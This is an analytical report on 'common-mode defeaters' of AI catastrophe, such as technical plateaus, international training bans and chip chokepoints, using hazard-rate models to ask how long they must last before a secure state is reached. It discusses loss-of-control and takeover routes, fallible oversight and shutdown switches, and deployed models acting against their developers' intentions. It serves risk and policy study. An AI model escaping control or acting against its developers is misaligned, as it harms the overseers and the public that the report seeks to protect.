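# Common-mode defeaters of AI catastrophe: how long must they last?

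## What are the defeaters, and what does it mean for one to last?

A common-mode defeater of AI catastrophe is a single condition that, while it holds, blocks every route from advanced AI to catastrophe. A lasting stall in AI progress would be one, and so would an effective worldwide agreement to stop building more capable systems. The name comes from engineering, where a common-mode failure is one cause that disables several safeguards together, such as a flood that disables a power station's main pump and all its backups. Here the single cause stops the dangers instead of the safeguards.

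In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne use "catastrophe" for cases in which AI systems kill millions of people or more. They reserve "existential risk" for extinction, a drastic fall in human numbers that lasts thousands of years, and a world so dominated by AI systems that people can no longer make meaningful choices. They note that their argument works under either definition.

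### Four routes and what they share

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, identify four routes to AI catastrophe. They write for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants an international halt to work on the most capable AI systems. Loss of control means that AI systems with goals their makers did not intend operate outside human control, with "no clear path to regaining control", in the words of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). Misuse means that malicious or careless people cause mass harm with AI, for instance by designing a biological weapon. War becomes a route if AI upsets the balance of power between states, which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue would make great powers more likely to fight. Concentration of power leads, at worst, to a worldwide authoritarian regime that nobody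 can remove.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) groups risks differently, into malicious use, malfunctions (which include loss of control) and systemic risks such as disruption of labour markets. It has no separate heading for war or concentration of power.

People who think catastrophe is likely often point out that there are many routes to it, so blocking one leaves the others open. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the four routes has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe, independently of the rest. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9⁴, about 34%. Closing off misuse completely lowers that only to 27%. But all four routes require somebody to build AI capable enough to do the damage. If there is an even chance that nobody ever does, the total halves to 17%, even without progress on misuse, war or anything else.

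A real condition can block three routes and leave the fourth partly open, so actual candidates meet the ideal of blocking every route to varying degrees. In Barnett and Scher's ratings, an international halt reduces the risk from loss of control, misuse and war to "low" but leaves the risk of a harmful political lock-in at "mid", the same as in a lightly regulated world like today's. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, concede that the halt they drafted would open some paths to authoritarian rule, though they think the current course carries more of that risk.

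### Four kinds of defeater

In a technical plateau, AI progress stalls because the science is too hard. Companies might keep spending, but each generation of models would improve less on the last, perhaps because developers had run out of human-written text to train on, or because the current kind of model could not learn to plan and nobody found a replacement. Cappelen and colleagues define the plateau strictly, requiring progress to stop below the level at which AI could destroy humanity, either by going rogue or in the hands of terrorists. They argue that AI would not need to reach superintelligence (greatly exceeding the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks) to be this dangerous, since millions of AIs of roughly human ability, in charge of much of the economy and of weapons systems, might be enough.

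A coordination regime stops development by agreement. Scher and colleagues have drafted one in which the United States and China lead a coalition that bans any training run above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as many operations to train as the ban would allow. The coalition also restricts research into better training methods. Its inspectors locate existing AI chips and track new ones, and nobody may keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s (a leading AI chip; 16 cost about $500,000 in 2025) outside a monitored facility. People could keep using today's safe systems.

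How much time such a regime gains depends a good deal on who joins. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. They also estimate that if the two countries made a deal without global enforcement, the next closest developer would catch up in perhaps a couple of years.

A supply chokepoint exists where one firm or country makes something that everybody needs. Modern AI chips depend on extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print very small circuit patterns onto silicon. The Dutch company ASML is their only manufacturer, according to The Decoder's *The company with a monopoly on AI's most critical machine*. Only 314 of the machines are in operation worldwide, 26 have been retired and none is in mainland China, according to 凤凰网's *ASML CEO富凯：我们注重商业信誉* (2026), a Chinese news portal article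 that cites documents published earlier by foreign media. A government or alliance with authority over ASML's sales could in principle ration the growth of computing power everywhere.

The EUV chokepoint would become a defeater only if governments used it to stop dangerous AI everywhere, and nobody is doing that now. Export controls keep EUV machines out of one country, while ASML planned to build at least 60 standard ones in 2026, 36% more than the year before. Others are also trying to bypass the chokepoint. The Washington Examiner's *Semiconductor supplier ASML continues to dominate, but for how long?* describes three American start-ups whose technologies could eventually challenge ASML, and enormous Chinese spending on alternatives.

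Under a lead for defence, dangerous AI exists, but the people guarding against it stay ahead. Software makers repair flaws before attackers can exploit them, and laboratories spot a new pathogen and have a vaccine ready before it spreads. One proposal for achieving this is defensive acceleration, which means investing heavily in technologies that favour the defender. Barnett and Scher are pessimistic about it because some technologies, such as biological weapons, look much easier to use for attack than to defend against. Of the four defeaters, a defensive lead fits the definition least well. Defence has to win separately in computer networks, in biology and between armies, and a lead in one may do little for the others, whereas a plateau closes all the routes by removing what they share.

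### Arising and lasting

How likely a defeater is to arise and how long it would last are separate questions, though arguments about AI risk often conflate them. Someone who gives a strong treaty a 10% chance has not said whether it would last five years or five hundred. The two questions also require different evidence. Whether governments sign depends on the politics of the next few years, while the treaty's survival depends on pressures that mostly come later, such as cheating, changes of government and cheaper chips. For a plateau, the chance that current methods stop producing progress is likewise separate from the time until somebody thinks of a new method.

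Durations call for the idea of a hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that an event happens now, given that it has not happened yet. To get from a hazard rate to the chance that the event happens at some point within a period, add up the hazard over the whole period and call the sum H. The probability is then

P = 1 − exp(−H)

where exp(−H) is the chance of getting through the period without the event. The exponential appears because each moment's hazard removes a small fraction of whatever chance of survival is left, and a quantity that keeps losing a fixed fraction of itself shrinks exponentially.

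If the yearly hazard of catastrophe is 1% for a century, H is 100 × 0.01 = 1, so P is 1 − exp(−1), or about 63%. This is less than the 100% sum of the yearly hazards because a catastrophe in year 80, for example, can happen only if the first 79 years pass without one. P rises to 86% over two centuries and to more than 99% over five, and any constant hazard above zero, however small, brings it close to 100% if it lasts long enough.

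Hazards in the AI debate are sometimes stated per month. The AI Futures Project has proposed capping the existential risk that each leading company may run, giving 1% a month as an example. Gan (2026) builds an economic model of such limits in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* and calculates that a hazard of that size, over a year, gives an H of 0.12 and about an 11% chance of catastrophe.

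The same arithmetic applies to the defeater itself, with "the treaty collapses" in place of "catastrophe strikes". Suppose a loose treaty has a 60% chance of coming into force and then a 10% yearly hazard of collapse, while a strict one has a 20% chance and a 1% yearly hazard. Five years after the date they would take effect, the loose treaty has a 36% chance of being in force and the strict one 19%. After fifty years, the chances are 0.4% and 12%. Which is more worth working for depends on how long the treaty needs to last.

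Cappelen and colleagues look a few thousand years ahead and conclude that a ban on AI research would have to be an equilibrium, an arrangement that the parties have no incentive to leave. The formula supports this conclusion, since even a ban with a one-in-a-thousand chance of collapsing each year would have a 95% chance of collapsing within three thousand years. A constant hazard is only the simplest assumption, though, and real agreements may become more or less likely to collapse as they age.

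### The risk of waiting and the risk of moving

Whether delaying AI helps also depends on the kind of risk the world faces. State risk grows with the time spent in a dangerous condition, while step risk comes from making a transition, however long the transition takes. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal. In this comparison, the untreated illness is a state risk because every month of waiting adds to the chance of dying from it. The operation is a step risk because the patient faces it once, and delaying it by a month does not in itself make it safer.

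For AI, the step is the creation of the first superintelligence. According to *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022), total risk would spike during or just after it and then probably stop rising, because the catastrophe had happened or because the superintelligence could prevent any later one. Asteroid strikes, by contrast, are a state risk, which accumulates for as long as nobody can deflect asteroids.

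Gan finds both kinds of risk in AI development. A model already in use creates state risk, because each month gives it more chances to act against its developers' intentions. Training a stronger model, whose properties nobody yet knows, creates step risk. Slowing down spreads the same step over more months, which adds state risk without changing the step risk. A full pause removes the step risk while it lasts, but the state risk from existing models continues.

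A defeater that only postpones the step therefore leaves its danger intact, unless somebody uses the time to make the step safer. Waiting also carries risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) point out in *Existential Risk and Growth* that a growing economic literature treats a standstill in technology as perfectly safe, which it is not if any risky technology already exists. The size of this risk is disputed. According to *Superintelligence 27*, Bostrom's earlier view was that the state risks of the world before advanced AI are low relative to the step risk from AI. If that is right, the risk of waiting is small enough to accept so long as something useful comes of it.

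### Three terms from computing

Treaties and chokepoints mostly act on hardware, so their durability depends on three quantities. One is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that developers use to train a model. Gan, drawing on earlier measurements, reports that training compute has doubled about every six months since the early 2010s.

Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a given amount of training compute yields. It rises as developers improve their methods and data, so the best model anyone can train under a fixed compute limit gets more capable over time.

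An overhang is a stock of chips or unused methods that builds up during a pause and would speed development if the pause ended. In Gan's scenario, computing power keeps doubling every six months while a lab waits. A lab that starts a year late can therefore follow its original research path with an eighth of its compute instead of half.

### Permanent, or long enough?

Calls to stop AI development differ over how long the stop should last. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* opens by mentioning people who want "a pause or permanent halt". Barnett and Scher want a moratorium until the field has justified confidence that work can resume without catastrophic risk, which they say could take decades. Scher and colleagues quote a statement, signed by tens of thousands of people in late 2025, that asks for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is strong public support for building it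 and broad scientific consensus that developers can do so safely.

Each "until" assumes that the world can reach a secure state, one in which the total risk of catastrophe over all future time is low even without the restraint. If no such state is within reach, the defeater has to last forever, and a constant chance of failure each year, however small, makes its eventual failure almost certain. If one is within reach, the defeater has to last only until the world gets there, which leaves the question of how long that would take.

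## What is a secure state, and how low must risk stay?

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord calls this condition existential security and describes it as a place where existential risk "is low and stays low". The existential catastrophes he counts are extinction, a collapse from which humanity never recovers, and a dystopia it can never escape. A world under a tyranny that nobody can remove is therefore not secure, however small its chance of extinction.

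Ord divides the task into two parts, which people can work on at the same time. The first is to get out of immediate danger, and the second is to build safeguards that make later failure very unlikely. A moratorium on training larger models belongs to the first part, and a reliable way to check what an AI is trying to do belongs to the second. Once humanity is secure, it enters what Ord calls the long reflection, a period in which it can work out without hurry what future it wants before doing anything irreversible to bring it about.

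A secure state can still carry some risk. Ord thinks eliminating all risk is impossible and that trying to could be harmful, so he proposes a fixed budget of risk for the whole of the future, which each generation must use sparingly.

### The sum must be finite and small

The budget is H in the formula P = 1 − exp(−H), with the hazard summed over all future time instead of a century or two. Trammell and Aschenbrenner state the general condition that long-run survival is possible only if this sum is finite. A secure state also requires the sum to be small. For instance, keeping total risk below 5% requires H below about 0.051.

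A constant hazard fails this test because its sum over time grows without limit. At 0.1% a year, the chance of catastrophe within 1,000 years is 63%. The Stern Review, a British government report on the economics of climate change, used this rate for human extinction. At that rate, humanity has less than one chance in 22,000 of surviving 10,000 years, according to *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to critics of concern for the far future.

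Now let the hazard start at the same 0.1% a year but halve, smoothly, every 50 years. The sum over all time is

H = 0.001 × 50 / ln 2 ≈ 0.072

and the total risk is about 7%, for ever. Half of that H accumulates in the first 50 years and 94% in the first 200, so the endless remainder costs very little. Ord gives a similar example in centuries. If the risk is 1% in the first century and falls by a tenth in each one after that, humanity has a better than 90% chance of never suffering a catastrophe.

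A finite sum can still be too large. If the hazard started at 1% a year, or took 500 years to halve instead of 50, H would be about 0.72 and the total risk 51%.

A hazard that falls towards zero too slowly still makes catastrophe certain eventually, but the decline need not be exponential to avoid this. Each path in this table starts at a hazard of 0.1% a year.

| Path of the yearly hazard | Catastrophe within 1,000 years | Within a million years | Ever |
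|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 63% | nearly 100% | 100% |
| Half the starting level after 50 years, a third after 100, a quarter after 150 | 14% | 39% | 100% |
| A quarter after 50 years, a ninth after 100, a sixteenth after 150 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Halves every 50 years | 7% | 7% | 7% |

The second path shows that the word "ever" can matter little in practice, since a 39% risk spread over a million years is far better than any prospect we have today. A constant annual risk would also be acceptable if it were tiny and the future had an end. If the last stars die in a trillion years, a risk of one in 100 trillion a year adds up to 1%. That is about a hundred million times lower than the ceiling Trammell and Aschenbrenner quote for natural disasters, one in 870,000 a year. They leave natural risk out of their calculations and ask only whether humanity avoids destroying itself. This makes little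 difference over 10,000 years, because natural disasters at that ceiling would add only about one percentage point.

### Candidate secure states

David Bernard, writing for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, lists what would have to be true for aligned AI, meaning AI that pursues the goals people intend, to end the danger from AI. It would have to be capable enough to deal with other existential risks and to stop any misaligned AI that appeared later. It would have to stay aligned indefinitely and never be controlled by people who would use it to do great harm. There would also have to be no unforeseen fatal danger.

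**Well-founded alignment methods** would let developers know, before they switch a system on, that it has the goals they meant to give it. The methods would have to keep working on systems more capable than any they had been tested on, and everyone able to build such systems would have to use them. Even then, they would close only one of the four routes to catastrophe, because an AI that does what its owner wants would do so even if the owner were a terrorist or an aspiring dictator.

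**Trustworthy AI that helps keep the peace** would go further, by detecting weapons programmes and blocking misaligned rivals. *Extinction risk and longtermism* discusses the strongest version, in which a single benign superintelligence gains a permanent advantage over all competitors and neutralises the other existential risks. Bernard doubts how much even a very capable AI could do, because wars between great powers may be harder to prevent than natural disasters, and developers may have to give up some capability to make a system safe. He also asks what freedoms people would have to surrender to such a system, and when the loss of freedom would become unacceptable.

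**Defences that outpace attacks** would leave many people with access to dangerous technology but make it much less useful to an attacker. The researcher Carl Shulman expects cheap detectors, barriers and sterilisation to make civilisation immune to biological threats, and he expects small local supply chains to regrow after a disaster. The defences would have to work even against weapons nobody has invented yet. If attack is inherently easier than defence in some field, safety there depends on stopping people from using the weapons at all, which Bernard thinks might take more surveillance than voters would accept.

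**Institutions able to enforce limits indefinitely** are the fourth candidate. Shulman imagines AI police systems that enforce treaties against war with weapons of mass destruction for billions of years. A commenter on *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, an online post by the philosopher David Thorstad, thought people organised in new ways could achieve similar stability by constantly correcting their own errors. The commenter also thought nobody is close to knowing how to do this.

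This last candidate looks a lot like a permanent defeater. Whether it is a secure state depends on the institution's own chance of failing, which must meet the same condition as every other hazard. A treaty body with a constant 1% chance of collapse each year does not qualify, but one that learned from its mistakes, so that its yearly chance of collapse started low and kept halving, might qualify.

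The candidates also depend on one another. A peacekeeping AI or an AI police force is useful only if somebody has first solved alignment, and good alignment methods need an institution to ensure everyone uses them.

### How could anyone tell?

Nobody can measure the total risk of the future, and a record without catastrophes is only weak evidence that the risk is low. If the hazard were 0.1% a year, there would still be about a 5% chance of going 3,000 years without a catastrophe. It would therefore take about 3,000 years to rule out that hazard with 95% confidence from the record alone, and a constant hazard of 0.1% a year is still far from secure.

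So the case would have to rest mostly on knowing why the risk was low. For alignment, this would require a tested explanation of why a method should work on systems stronger than those already built, and independent teams would need to have tried hard to break the method and repeatedly failed. Data on near misses would help, because near misses are more common than catastrophes and a falling trend would show up sooner. It would also matter whether scientists were still discovering new ways to cause mass destruction. Ord suggests that the stock of such technologies may be limited, in which case the discoveries would eventually stop. Bernard is less sure, since even a limited stock may contain something dangerous that nobody has thought of. Advocates of a pause try to turn such evidence into exit conditions, which are stated tests for lifting a restraint.

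Suppose experts are 90% confident that the world has reached a state with a 7% total risk of catastrophe, and that if they are wrong, lifting the restraint eventually leads to catastrophe. The overall risk is then 0.9 × 7% + 10%, or about 16%. Most of that comes from the chance that the experts are wrong, so better evidence about whether the world has reached that state could help more than making the state itself safer.

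### Does a time of perils end?

The idea that humanity is passing through a dangerous period and will be safe afterwards goes back to the astronomer Carl Sagan, who called the period the "time of perils". Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* (2023) that people who worry about existential risk rely heavily on this idea without giving good enough reasons to believe it.

He begins with a simple model in which every century of human life has the same value, v, and the same risk of extinction, r. The expected value of the future is then v(1 − r)/r. If r is 20%, roughly what many pessimists estimate for this century, the future is worth only 4v.

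Suppose we cut this century's risk by a fraction f. The chance of surviving the century rises by f × r, and surviving it is worth an expected v/r, so the cut is worth f × v. The r cancels because higher risk means there is more to prevent but also less future to save. Even eliminating this century's risk is worth only one extra century, because the survivors face the same risk in the next.

Thorstad then assumes that risk stays at 20% per century for N centuries before dropping permanently to a lower level. The table gives his results for a 10% cut in this century's risk (from 20% to 18%), measured in centuries of human life at today's value.

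| Length of the dangerous period | Later risk 1% per century | Later risk 0.1% | Later risk 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 centuries | 1.6 | 16 | 160 |
| 10 centuries | 0.4 | 2.8 | 26.9 |
| 20 centuries | 0.1 | 0.4 | 3.0 |
| 50 centuries | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The values are large only when the period of danger is short and the risk afterward is very low. At a risk of 20% per century, the chance of surviving two centuries is 64%, but the chance of surviving fifty is about one in 70,000, so what comes after a danger that long hardly matters.

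Thorstad examines three reasons to expect a short period of danger followed by a steep drop in risk. The first is that humanity will grow wiser. He finds this vague, and where he can put a number on it, the effect is too small. Uniting countries that each hold at least 5% of the world's people would give a government at most twenty times as many people to care about, but risk needs to fall by much more than that. The second is that richer societies spend more on safety. He takes this more seriously, but objects that countries underspend on protection that benefits everyone, and that safety technology can itself be dangerous, since a machine that deflects asteroids away from Earth could also send one towards it. The third is that humanity will settle space. This helps against asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord puts all natural risk over the next century at one in 10,000, compared with one in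 six for existential risk as a whole, and a few colonists on Mars would be little protection from a hostile superintelligence.

In a footnote, Thorstad sets aside the possibility that AI itself ends the danger, for instance by putting civilisation under the control of a single entity able to manage the risks. He says this raises too many questions for one paper. That is a large omission for this report, because three of the four candidates above rely on AI, and the fourth may too.

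**Wealth.** Trammell and Aschenbrenner have rebuilt the economic argument since Thorstad criticised an earlier draft. In their illustrative model the hazard is proportional to A^α × x^β, where A is the level of technology and x is the share of possible consumption that society allows itself. With x fixed, better technology raises the hazard, which answers Thorstad's complaint that the old model attributed risk to consumption. Actual consumption is A × x, so a society that held its consumption fixed could lower x as technology advanced. The hazard would then be proportional to A^(α − β), which shrinks as A grows because the model assumes that β is larger than α. If technology grows at 2% a year and β exceeds α by 0.7, the hazard halves about every 50 years, as in the worked example earlier.

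People would probably not hold consumption fixed, but they would give up a growing share of it for safety as they got richer, because an extra purchase means less to the rich and they have more to lose by dying. This holds even if the planner in the model does not care about the distant future. But the model assumes a single planner acting for everybody, so it does not answer Thorstad's worry about countries that leave safety to one another. The other weak point is β, because nobody has measured how much safety the world could gain by forgoing some uses of AI.

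Several replies dispute the simple model's assumption of constant risk. Shulman, citing the economist Martin Weitzman, points out that when the true rate is unknown, the chance of long-run survival depends mostly on the lowest plausible rate. Suppose the annual hazard is fixed and equally likely to be 0.1% or 0.001%. The chance of surviving 10,000 years is then 45%, nearly all of it from the case with the lower hazard. Averaging the two rates first would wrongly give 0.6%. Ord (2023) generalizes this in *The Lindy Effect*, showing that things that have lasted longer can have longer futures ahead of them even if their hazard is constant or rising, provided its size is unknown.

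This is a good reason to reject confident predictions of doom. But it does not show that anybody can make the world secure, because the long futures occur mostly in worlds that were safe all along. A reader of Thorstad's post similarly argued that reducing risk is less valuable than it seems if the worlds where it prevents a catastrophe are mostly not the worlds with long futures.

Another reader argued that a return to safety is no stranger than the rival hypotheses. Risk cannot always have been as high as one in five per century, or humanity would probably not have survived, so the question is whether a recent rise will last or reverse. A second commenter answered that if big changes are rare, the present danger will probably persist, and that a slow oscillation would also keep risk high for a long time. The first reader admitted overlooking oscillation, but still doubted that such abstract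 reasoning could justify putting the chance of safety as low as one in 100,000.

**A small chance may be enough.** The philosopher Richard Yetter-Chappell replied that the time of perils hypothesis need not be probable, since even a 1% chance of an enormous future makes the expected stakes enormous. In *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)* (2025), Thorstad does not accept the 1% figure. The hypothesis combines four claims: risk is startlingly high now, it will drop within a few centuries, the drop will be by a factor of perhaps 10,000 to 100,000, and risk will then stay low for a million years or more. He says that such specific claims start with a tiny probability and need evidence to raise it. Yetter-Chappell answered in the comments that his point was about how expected value works, and that he was responding to a paper that had called the case for the hypothesis merely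 "inconclusive".

That exchange is about how much reducing existential risk is worth, and a 1% chance of a secure state might be enough to settle it. Somebody deciding how long an AI treaty must last needs to know whether a secure state is likely enough to plan around, and a 1% chance would not be. Estimates of the likelihood are personal judgements and vary widely. Shulman puts the chance of reaching a robustly safe state above 50%. *Extinction risk and longtermism* suggests a 5 or 10% chance that something will ensure humanity's long-term survival.

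Bernard's full case for the overwhelming importance of existential risk has 18 premises. Bernard assigns them no probabilities but thinks a low probability is reasonable for the whole case. Many of the premises concern ethics or how good the future would be, and only five concern whether AI lowers risk and keeps it low. If those five were independent and each 75% likely, there would be a 24% chance that all of them hold. At 50% each, the chance would be 3%. These figures are likely too low because the premises are surely not independent, since an AI that could solve the other risks could probably also stop a misaligned rival.

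### Security that comes too early

Ord's plan puts security first and reflection second, but some ways of becoming secure would leave little room for reflection. Nick Bostrom has argued that if a cheap technology could destroy civilisation, survival might require much stronger preventive policing and global governance. A government with those powers could become a permanent tyranny, or make caution so strict a norm that people stopped thinking freely. By Ord's definition, a permanent tyranny would itself be an existential catastrophe.

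Advanced AI makes the order harder to keep. If a superintelligence is to guard the world, somebody has to decide, before switching it on, what it should protect. That decision may settle many of the questions Ord wanted to leave for later. A more hopeful view is that a trustworthy superintelligence would help people think these questions through, so the long reflection might be short.

Bernard's requirement that AI stay aligned indefinitely illustrates the difficulty. He wants the AI to keep up with humanity's goals as they change, but he also wants nobody to be able to corrupt it. If nobody can change the AI's goals, it is safe from tampering but preserves its builders' values. If people can change its goals, later generations can correct the builders' mistakes, but a future dictator could also take control of it.

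Shulman's argument does not remove this problem. He expects the world to keep changing until it reaches a stable situation, but that situation might not be good. One partial answer is to make only a short list of prohibitions permanent, such as a ban on weapons that could kill everyone, and leave the rest open to revision. Even that requires an enforcer strong enough to uphold the list forever but unable to add to it.

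## Must a defeater hold for ever, or only until a secure state is reached?

A defeater may have to last as long as humanity hopes to survive, or only until people finish the work that makes it unnecessary. A permanent defeater must hold indefinitely because nobody is building anything to replace it. People expect a temporary defeater to end, and its value depends on what they achieve before it does. The labels describe how long a defeater is needed, so a treaty whose members do no safety research is a permanent defeater even if it collapses after ten years.

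### Surviving for a few thousand years

Cappelen and colleagues use the first standard. They start from an argument with two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. They describe four "survival stories", in each of which one premise is false. The first is a technical plateau, and the second is a worldwide ban on AI research, which they call a cultural plateau. In the other two, extremely powerful AI arrives, but either its goals give it no reason to destroy us (alignment) or people reliably detect and disable any system that would destroy us (oversight).

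The stories work as four layers of protection, so humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. If each layer has a 50% chance of working, given that the earlier ones have failed, the chance of destruction is 0.5⁴, or about 6%. That chance rises to 66% if each layer has a 10% chance of working, and falls to one in ten thousand if each has a 90% chance.

Each layer has to work for a few thousand years, which is a long time for a technical plateau to last. Cappelen and colleagues point out that obstacles such as a shortage of human-written text may matter more over the next few decades than over millennia. Researchers would have that time to invent another kind of system, perhaps with help from AI.

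A ban would have to hold for just as long, despite the temptation to break it. Whoever develops advanced AI could gain enormously while sharing the risk with everybody else, so each party has a reason to cheat even if all of them think the ban is wise. A mild ban, which allowed current systems but not human-level ones, would have a fuzzy boundary. Cappelen and colleagues also consider banning all machine learning, or even programming languages. They think accidents could build support for a ban, citing the Hindenburg disaster, which ended the development of airships. But they add that no such lesson has ever shaped a technology for as long as a thousand years.

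They say that their challenges could also apply to shorter periods, but they give no separate estimates. Some of the challenges are clearly weaker over shorter periods. For example, a ban with a 0.1% yearly chance of collapse has only a 3% chance of collapsing within thirty years. A thirty-year ban also doesn't have to be an equilibrium, as long as it takes more than thirty years to break down.

Several critics have questioned how the long horizon affects the argument. Svarc, in *Defending Alignment*, notes that both premises need to include the time frame, and compares AI systems to nation-states, which also have conflicting goals but do not inevitably destroy humanity. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne reply that over thousands of years states pose a serious risk of causing an extinction-level catastrophe. If so, the horizon is less useful for judging AI policy, since hardly any human arrangement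 would pass the same test.

The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh argues that even a technical plateau might not keep us safe. People could build fairly weak AI into banks, armies and governments until these systems became so fragile that one shock brought them down together, much as in a financial crisis. Cappelen and colleagues reply that they would not call it a technical plateau if weak AI could cause extinction over hundreds of years. This means AI has to stall at a lower level to count as a plateau over a longer period.

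Vredenburgh also worries about the horizon decision-makers choose. Each new AI system may add so little risk that its benefits seem to outweigh that risk, even when the combined risk from all of them would justify a ban. A government that considers one system at a time might therefore never impose one.

The philosopher Leonard Dung objects that the four stories may leave out some ways to survive, so that the method gives only an upper bound on the risk. Dung's example is a world in which many powerful AI systems keep one another in check. Cappelen and colleagues accept this as a fifth story but doubt that the omissions change the total risk much.

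A temporary ban that gives researchers time to solve alignment is also easy to undervalue, because over thousands of years it counts as a failed ban. Its benefit appears only as a higher chance that alignment succeeds afterwards. In one of the paper's examples, a technical plateau has a 5% chance of saving humanity, a ban 30%, alignment 20% and oversight 10%, which makes the chance of destruction 48%. If the ban always lasted long enough to raise alignment's chance to 50%, even when it eventually failed, the chance of destruction would be 30%.

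### Lasting until the work is done

Sterri and Skjelbred, in *Automation and Its Discontents*, introduce the second standard, that a defeater must hold only until a secure state is reached. They count temporary moratoria as bans because these can allow time for research on alignment and oversight, and they say that reliable alignment and control would be much better than a blanket ban. In their best case, AI capabilities stay frozen for decades while alignment research continues, until people can safely lift the ban.

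Some people hope that workers angry about automation will create political pressure for a permanent ban. Cappelen and colleagues doubt this, because they know of no good case in which unrest over automation led to one. Such unrest has tended to cause temporary delays instead. If a defeater only has to hold until a secure state is reached, a temporary delay could be enough.

That standard makes sense only if there is a secure state to reach. The LessWrong essay *How hard a problem is alignment?* argues that an enforced pause would be the only rational course if there were clear evidence that alignment is impossible. That pause would have to be permanent unless there were another route to security.

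Cappelen and colleagues raise a similar difficulty for oversight. Most safety techniques depend on something fallible, such as a human supervisor or a shutdown switch. To protect humanity for thousands of years, these techniques would have to be nearly perfect. AI could help improve them, but progress in safety would sometimes fall behind progress in capability, and enough of these dangerous periods would eventually lead to disaster. Success might not last, because developers with a safe system would be tempted to build a more powerful one.

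If this is right, no preparation during a ban would make it safe to lift. The argument is strongest if AI keeps getting more powerful for ever and each advance brings a new danger of similar size. If the dangers shrank quickly enough, the total risk could stay small. Developers could also stop at a level they understood, but making everyone stop there would require another lasting limit.

### The odds of finishing in time

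If a secure state is within reach, let L be the defeater's lifespan and T the time needed to reach that state, both measured from today. The defeater meets the second standard if L is greater than T.

The simplest version gives the defeater a constant hazard rate λ of ending and the work a constant rate μ of reaching security, and treats the two as independent. The chance that the defeater still holds after t years is exp(−λt), and the chance that the work is still unfinished is exp(−μt). Multiplying them gives exp(−(λ + μ)t), the chance that the race is still undecided. In the next short interval, dt, the work reaches security with probability μ dt. Adding up these chances over all future times gives

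P(L > T) = ∫₀^∞ μ exp(−(λ + μ)t) dt = μ / (μ + λ)

So the chance that security comes first is its share of the combined rate.

For illustration, suppose a treaty has a 48% chance of ending within ten years, a figure taken from the historical record of arms control and technology bans. Then exp(−10λ) = 0.52, so λ, the rate at which the treaty ends, is about 0.065 a year. Suppose also that the median time to a secure state is 15 years, which is purely an assumption. Then μ, the rate at which a secure state is reached, is ln 2 / 15, or about 0.046 a year. The chance of reaching a secure state before the treaty ends is 0.046 / (0.046 + 0.065), or about 41%.

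| Change to the example | λ per year | μ per year | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.065 | 0.046 | 41% |
| Treaty lasts twice as long | 0.033 | 0.046 | 59% |
| Work goes twice as fast | 0.065 | 0.092 | 59% |
| Treaty ends at twice the rate | 0.131 | 0.046 | 26% |
| Work takes twice as long | 0.065 | 0.023 | 26% |
| Treaty lasts twice as long, but so does the work | 0.033 | 0.023 | 41% |

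The chance of success depends only on the ratio of the two rates. Doubling the speed of the work raises that chance as much as doubling the life of the treaty, so it makes sense to pursue whichever is easier. Doing both would raise the chance to 74%.

The two standards require very different hazards. For a 90% chance of winning the race in this example, the treaty would need a hazard of about 0.5% a year, giving it a median life of 135 years. For a 90% chance of lasting three thousand years, it would need a hazard of about one in 28,000 a year, nearly 150 times lower.

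The simple formula probably overstates the chance of success. A constant μ means that the work could succeed tomorrow, but research and institution-building usually take some minimum time. If the work took exactly 15 years, the chance of success would be 37%. The formula also assumes that the defeater blocks every catastrophe while it holds. If a 1% yearly hazard remained, security would have to come before both the treaty's end and a catastrophe, and the chance of success would be μ / (μ + λ + 0.01), or 38%. Finally, the formula assumes that some secure state is reachable. If there were only an 80% chance of that, the original 41% would fall to 33%.

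Real hazards may also rise or fall as a defeater ages, which a single λ cannot capture. If a defeater fails before a secure state is reached, the world has to face advanced AI with whatever preparations it has made by then, but catastrophe is still not certain.

### What people build in the meantime

Because of this race, we should also ask what people are building while each kind of defeater holds, and whether the defeater slows them down.

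During a technical plateau, researchers could study the same models for years without stronger ones making their results obsolete. Nobody would have to enforce anything, and no rule would get in the way of safety work. But researchers would also not get better AI assistants, and they might lose much of their motivation for the work. Cappelen and colleagues say that we would have to do very little to avoid doom in a technical plateau. That is true if the plateau is permanent. A temporary plateau may be the easiest time anyone will ever have to prepare, and people who think it is permanent will miss that opportunity.

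A treaty gives its members a clearer reason to prepare, and some of what they build to run it, such as inspection methods, could form part of a secure state. It is unclear how a treaty would affect alignment research. Sterri and Skjelbred warn that under a ban driven by labour movements, the public might see alignment research as a step towards systems that take people's jobs, and that governments might ban it too. But they also think labour movements may be able to tell alignment research from capability research and let alignment research continue.

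The distinction is hard to draw in practice, since a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product. Sterri and Skjelbred note that alignment techniques have arguably been crucial to AI's commercial success. A strict ban closes more loopholes but stops more safety work. Banning all machine learning, for example, would end most experiments on alignment. If that doubled both how long the ban lasted and how long the work took, the chance of success would not change. If the ban stopped the work completely, μ would be zero and the ban would have to last for ever.

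A supply chokepoint limits computing power but produces no safety research by itself. Unless the government that controls it reserves some computing power for safety researchers, they face the same shortage as everyone else. The chokepoint also gives the countries it excludes a strong reason to build their own chip industries while it lasts.

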